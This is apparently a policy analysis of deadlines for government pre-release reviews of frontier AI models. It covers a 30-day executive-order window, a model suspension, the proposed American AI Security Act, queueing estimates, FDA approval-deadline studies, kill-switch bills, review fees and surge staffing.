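The right default when a deadline expires depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. In the earlier example, a model brings a benefit of 10 units a month for 12 months and has a 5% chance of a latent flaw. Suppose a month has passed and the reviewers are certain to finish in one more. If the release is irreversible and a flaw would cause a loss of 600 units, releasing the model now is worth 80 units and waiting is worth 95. Waiting would be worthwhile as long as the review finished within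 about two and a half months from now. If the developer could withdraw the model at a loss of 60 units, releasing it now would be worth 102, which is more than the 95 from waiting, so the developer should not wait. An expired deadline is therefore a much better reason to release a hosted model than to publish weights.

Releasing under restrictions is a reasonable compromise for many hosted models. The developer could limit access to approved users, keep the strictest safeguards on and postpone releasing the weights until the review is complete. Somebody still has to check that the restrictions work and set a date for deciding whether to lift them, because temporary restrictions could otherwise last as long as the model does.

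### How the American window became 30 days

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026, but rejected the draft a few hours before. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR called the change a minor win for the technology industry, because the rest of the order was substantially the same.

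The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because a release to trusted partners comes first. The government might also get much less than 30 days for its review, since the order's text in the Federal Register sets no minimum. The text also doesn't specify what happens if a review is unfinished when the time runs out. In principle, the developer can go ahead with the release, and the order gives the government no power to extend the review period.

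Companies have reasons to plan for the full 30 days anyway. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to consider allowing for that period in their launch schedules and warn customers about possible delays. They add that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

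The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed how disruptive a government intervention without a timetable can be. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five senators, gives the details. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The government didn't disclose its security concern, which was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

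The suspension lasted 18 days, less than the order's 30-day window, so its length was probably less of a problem than the lack of notice. Customers can plan around a launch that is a month late more easily than around a model that stops working mid-project. The senators asked the administration for decision timelines, standards for emergency action and a way for companies to appeal. They also worried that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, and mentioned that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. That rise is at most evidence of what investors expected, not of how many customers switched.

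### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act would make NSA reviews mandatory. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argued in June, in his *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, that the government couldn't count on every developer to cooperate. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* covered his announcement of the bill in September. He and Mike Lawler, a Republican, formally introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk.

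Under the bill, a developer would give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to assess whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

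Under the bill, if the NSA finished its review in time, the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. A developer that expected demanding recommendations would therefore benefit from a slow review. To keep developers from gaining by delay, the regulations could start the clock only once the NSA had working access and complete documents, and pause it while the developer was late with an answer or changed the model. The regulations would also need to limit these pauses, or reviewers could avoid the deadline by repeatedly asking for more information.

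The queueing model gives a rough estimate of how often reviews might run out of time. Suppose the agency had one team whose reviews averaged three weeks, and it dropped a review when its deadline passed. If there were enough releases to keep the team busy 80% of the time when it finished every review, about 38% of releases would go ahead with their reviews unfinished under a 30-day limit. The share would be 21% if every review could last 60 days. If the workload were 95% instead of 80%, the shares would be 40% and 25%. Developers would never wait more than 60 days, so a heavier workload would mainly lead to more unfinished reviews.

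These shares are probably too high, because M/M/1 assumes that a few reviews take far longer than average. Under that assumption, 24% of reviews would run past 30 days even with no queue. The agency could also do better by deciding early which reviews it could finish and concentrating on the most dangerous models. But it would certainly need more than one team if many models were covered. If all 13 of the half-year's launches by OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, the agency would need at least three teams if each review took the full 30 days, and at least five if each took 60.

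By mid-November, the bill had not advanced beyond referral to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican is president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Democrats as still divided over whether to create a special committee on AI.

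### Evidence from drug approval

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employ more reviewers, and the agency commits to acting on most drug applications within a target time. Congress must renew the fees every five years, so the agency has a strong reason to meet its targets.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied when the FDA approved new drugs and what happened to those drugs afterwards. Approvals became concentrated in the weeks before the deadlines. The researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

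| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems. If, for example, 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply a rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before the deadline, with an interval from 2.6% to 36%. The comparison also can't completely separate the effects of haste from the possibility that difficult drugs take longer to review.

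In a letter to the same journal, FDA officials argued that the data contained errors and that the association did not hold up after correction. Carpenter and his co-authors stood by their main finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that those approvals had more safety problems afterwards. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines interfered with discussion late in a review. The second study strengthens the case that deadlines can affect quality, although the same researcher led both studies.

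Some of this probably carries over to AI. Model reviewers are also scarce, the hardest questions often remain open until the end, and a flaw may become apparent only after release. Reviewers may also accept an ambiguous result because the deadline is near.

But an FDA deadline is a target for making a decision, and the agency can meet it by telling the company that the drug isn't ready. If the agency misses the target, the drug stays off the market. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could deploy a model after a missed deadline, so unfinished reviews are a risk as well as rushed ones. The FDA's targets are also much longer, at six months for priority drugs and ten or more for standard ones, and a drug doesn't change from week to week while the agency reviews it. We therefore can't apply the odds ratios to AI models. A government could still record how many days remained when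 each review ended, and later check whether models cleared just before the deadline had more problems.

### Whether reviews should have a limit

Predictability is a strong argument for fixed limits. A developer that knows the longest possible wait can book outside testers, arrange computing power and give customers a realistic date. A limit also makes it harder for an agency to avoid a difficult decision by never finishing the review. Officials may be inclined to delay because they could face hearings if they clear a model that later causes a disaster, while few people will notice the attacks a delayed model could have helped prevent.

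Earlier access can also help defenders, and it doesn't always require an earlier public release. Warner's bill would set up a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure could study how frontier models affect their systems before release. A hospital network could use it to find weaknesses and repair them while the review continued. This would weaken one of the main arguments for a short deadline, at least for organisations with the staff to use the test-bed.

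The argument for requiring clearance before release, however long the review takes, is that a model is no less dangerous when its reviewers are busy with another launch. A deadline that ends in release can also make it easier for a government to understaff its reviews, since the public bears the risk and no queue forms to reveal the shortage. And the models that need the longest reviews, such as ones with conflicting biology results, are the most likely to be released before their reviews are finished.

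This argument is weaker for a modest upgrade to a hosted model. A review with no time limit could also be used against a company for political reasons, so reviewers should at least have to state what remains unresolved and who will decide. An agency could set a deadline for that explanation without automatically approving the model's release when the deadline passes.

Deadlines would be safer if the government could stop a model after release. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down systems after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

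However, the kill-switch bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, the power wouldn't apply to a model in its first months, when an unfinished review matters most. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, where the Hugging Face attack began. Neither power could recall published weights.

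### Fees, surge staff and earlier access

Adding reviewers can shorten the wait without making the reviews shallower. For the example team that is busy 80% of the time, adding a second team without adding releases would cut the average wait from 12 weeks to about four days. Each team would be busy only 40% of the time. The teams could use the quiet weeks to build new tests, which they would need anyway, though a budget office might see the spare time as waste.

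Developers could pay for this through fees, as drug companies do. If an expert-week cost $10,000, a twelve-week review would cost $120,000, and 26 reviews a year would cost about $3.1 million. That is little for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, but almost a third of the $10 million that the Commerce Department's testing centre receives each year. The government should collect the fees whatever the result of the review, and preferably pool them, so that reviewers don't depend on pleasing one company. Fees tied to speed could create the kind of pressure that Carpenter's studies describe.

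Congress could instead fund the centre through general taxation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 draft that would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. Lawmakers would still have to appropriate the money, and the centre would have to find people to hire. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

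Surge staff could help when several models launch close together. A government could keep a list of specialists from universities, national laboratories and other agencies who would join a review for two or three weeks. They would need security clearances, agreed conflict-of-interest rules and practice with the testing software beforehand, because two weeks of preparation after a model arrived would use up almost half of a 30-day window. They would also have to leave other work at short notice, so the government would probably need to pay them for being available as well as for the weeks they worked.

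Earlier access would be less burdensome and wouldn't require a new law. If reviewers received a checkpoint eight weeks before the planned launch, they could do most of the slow work before a 30-day review period began, then use those 30 days to check what had changed. Some of the early work would be wasted, as in any early review, but reviewers would know sooner which questions they couldn't answer in time, while the developer could still move the launch.
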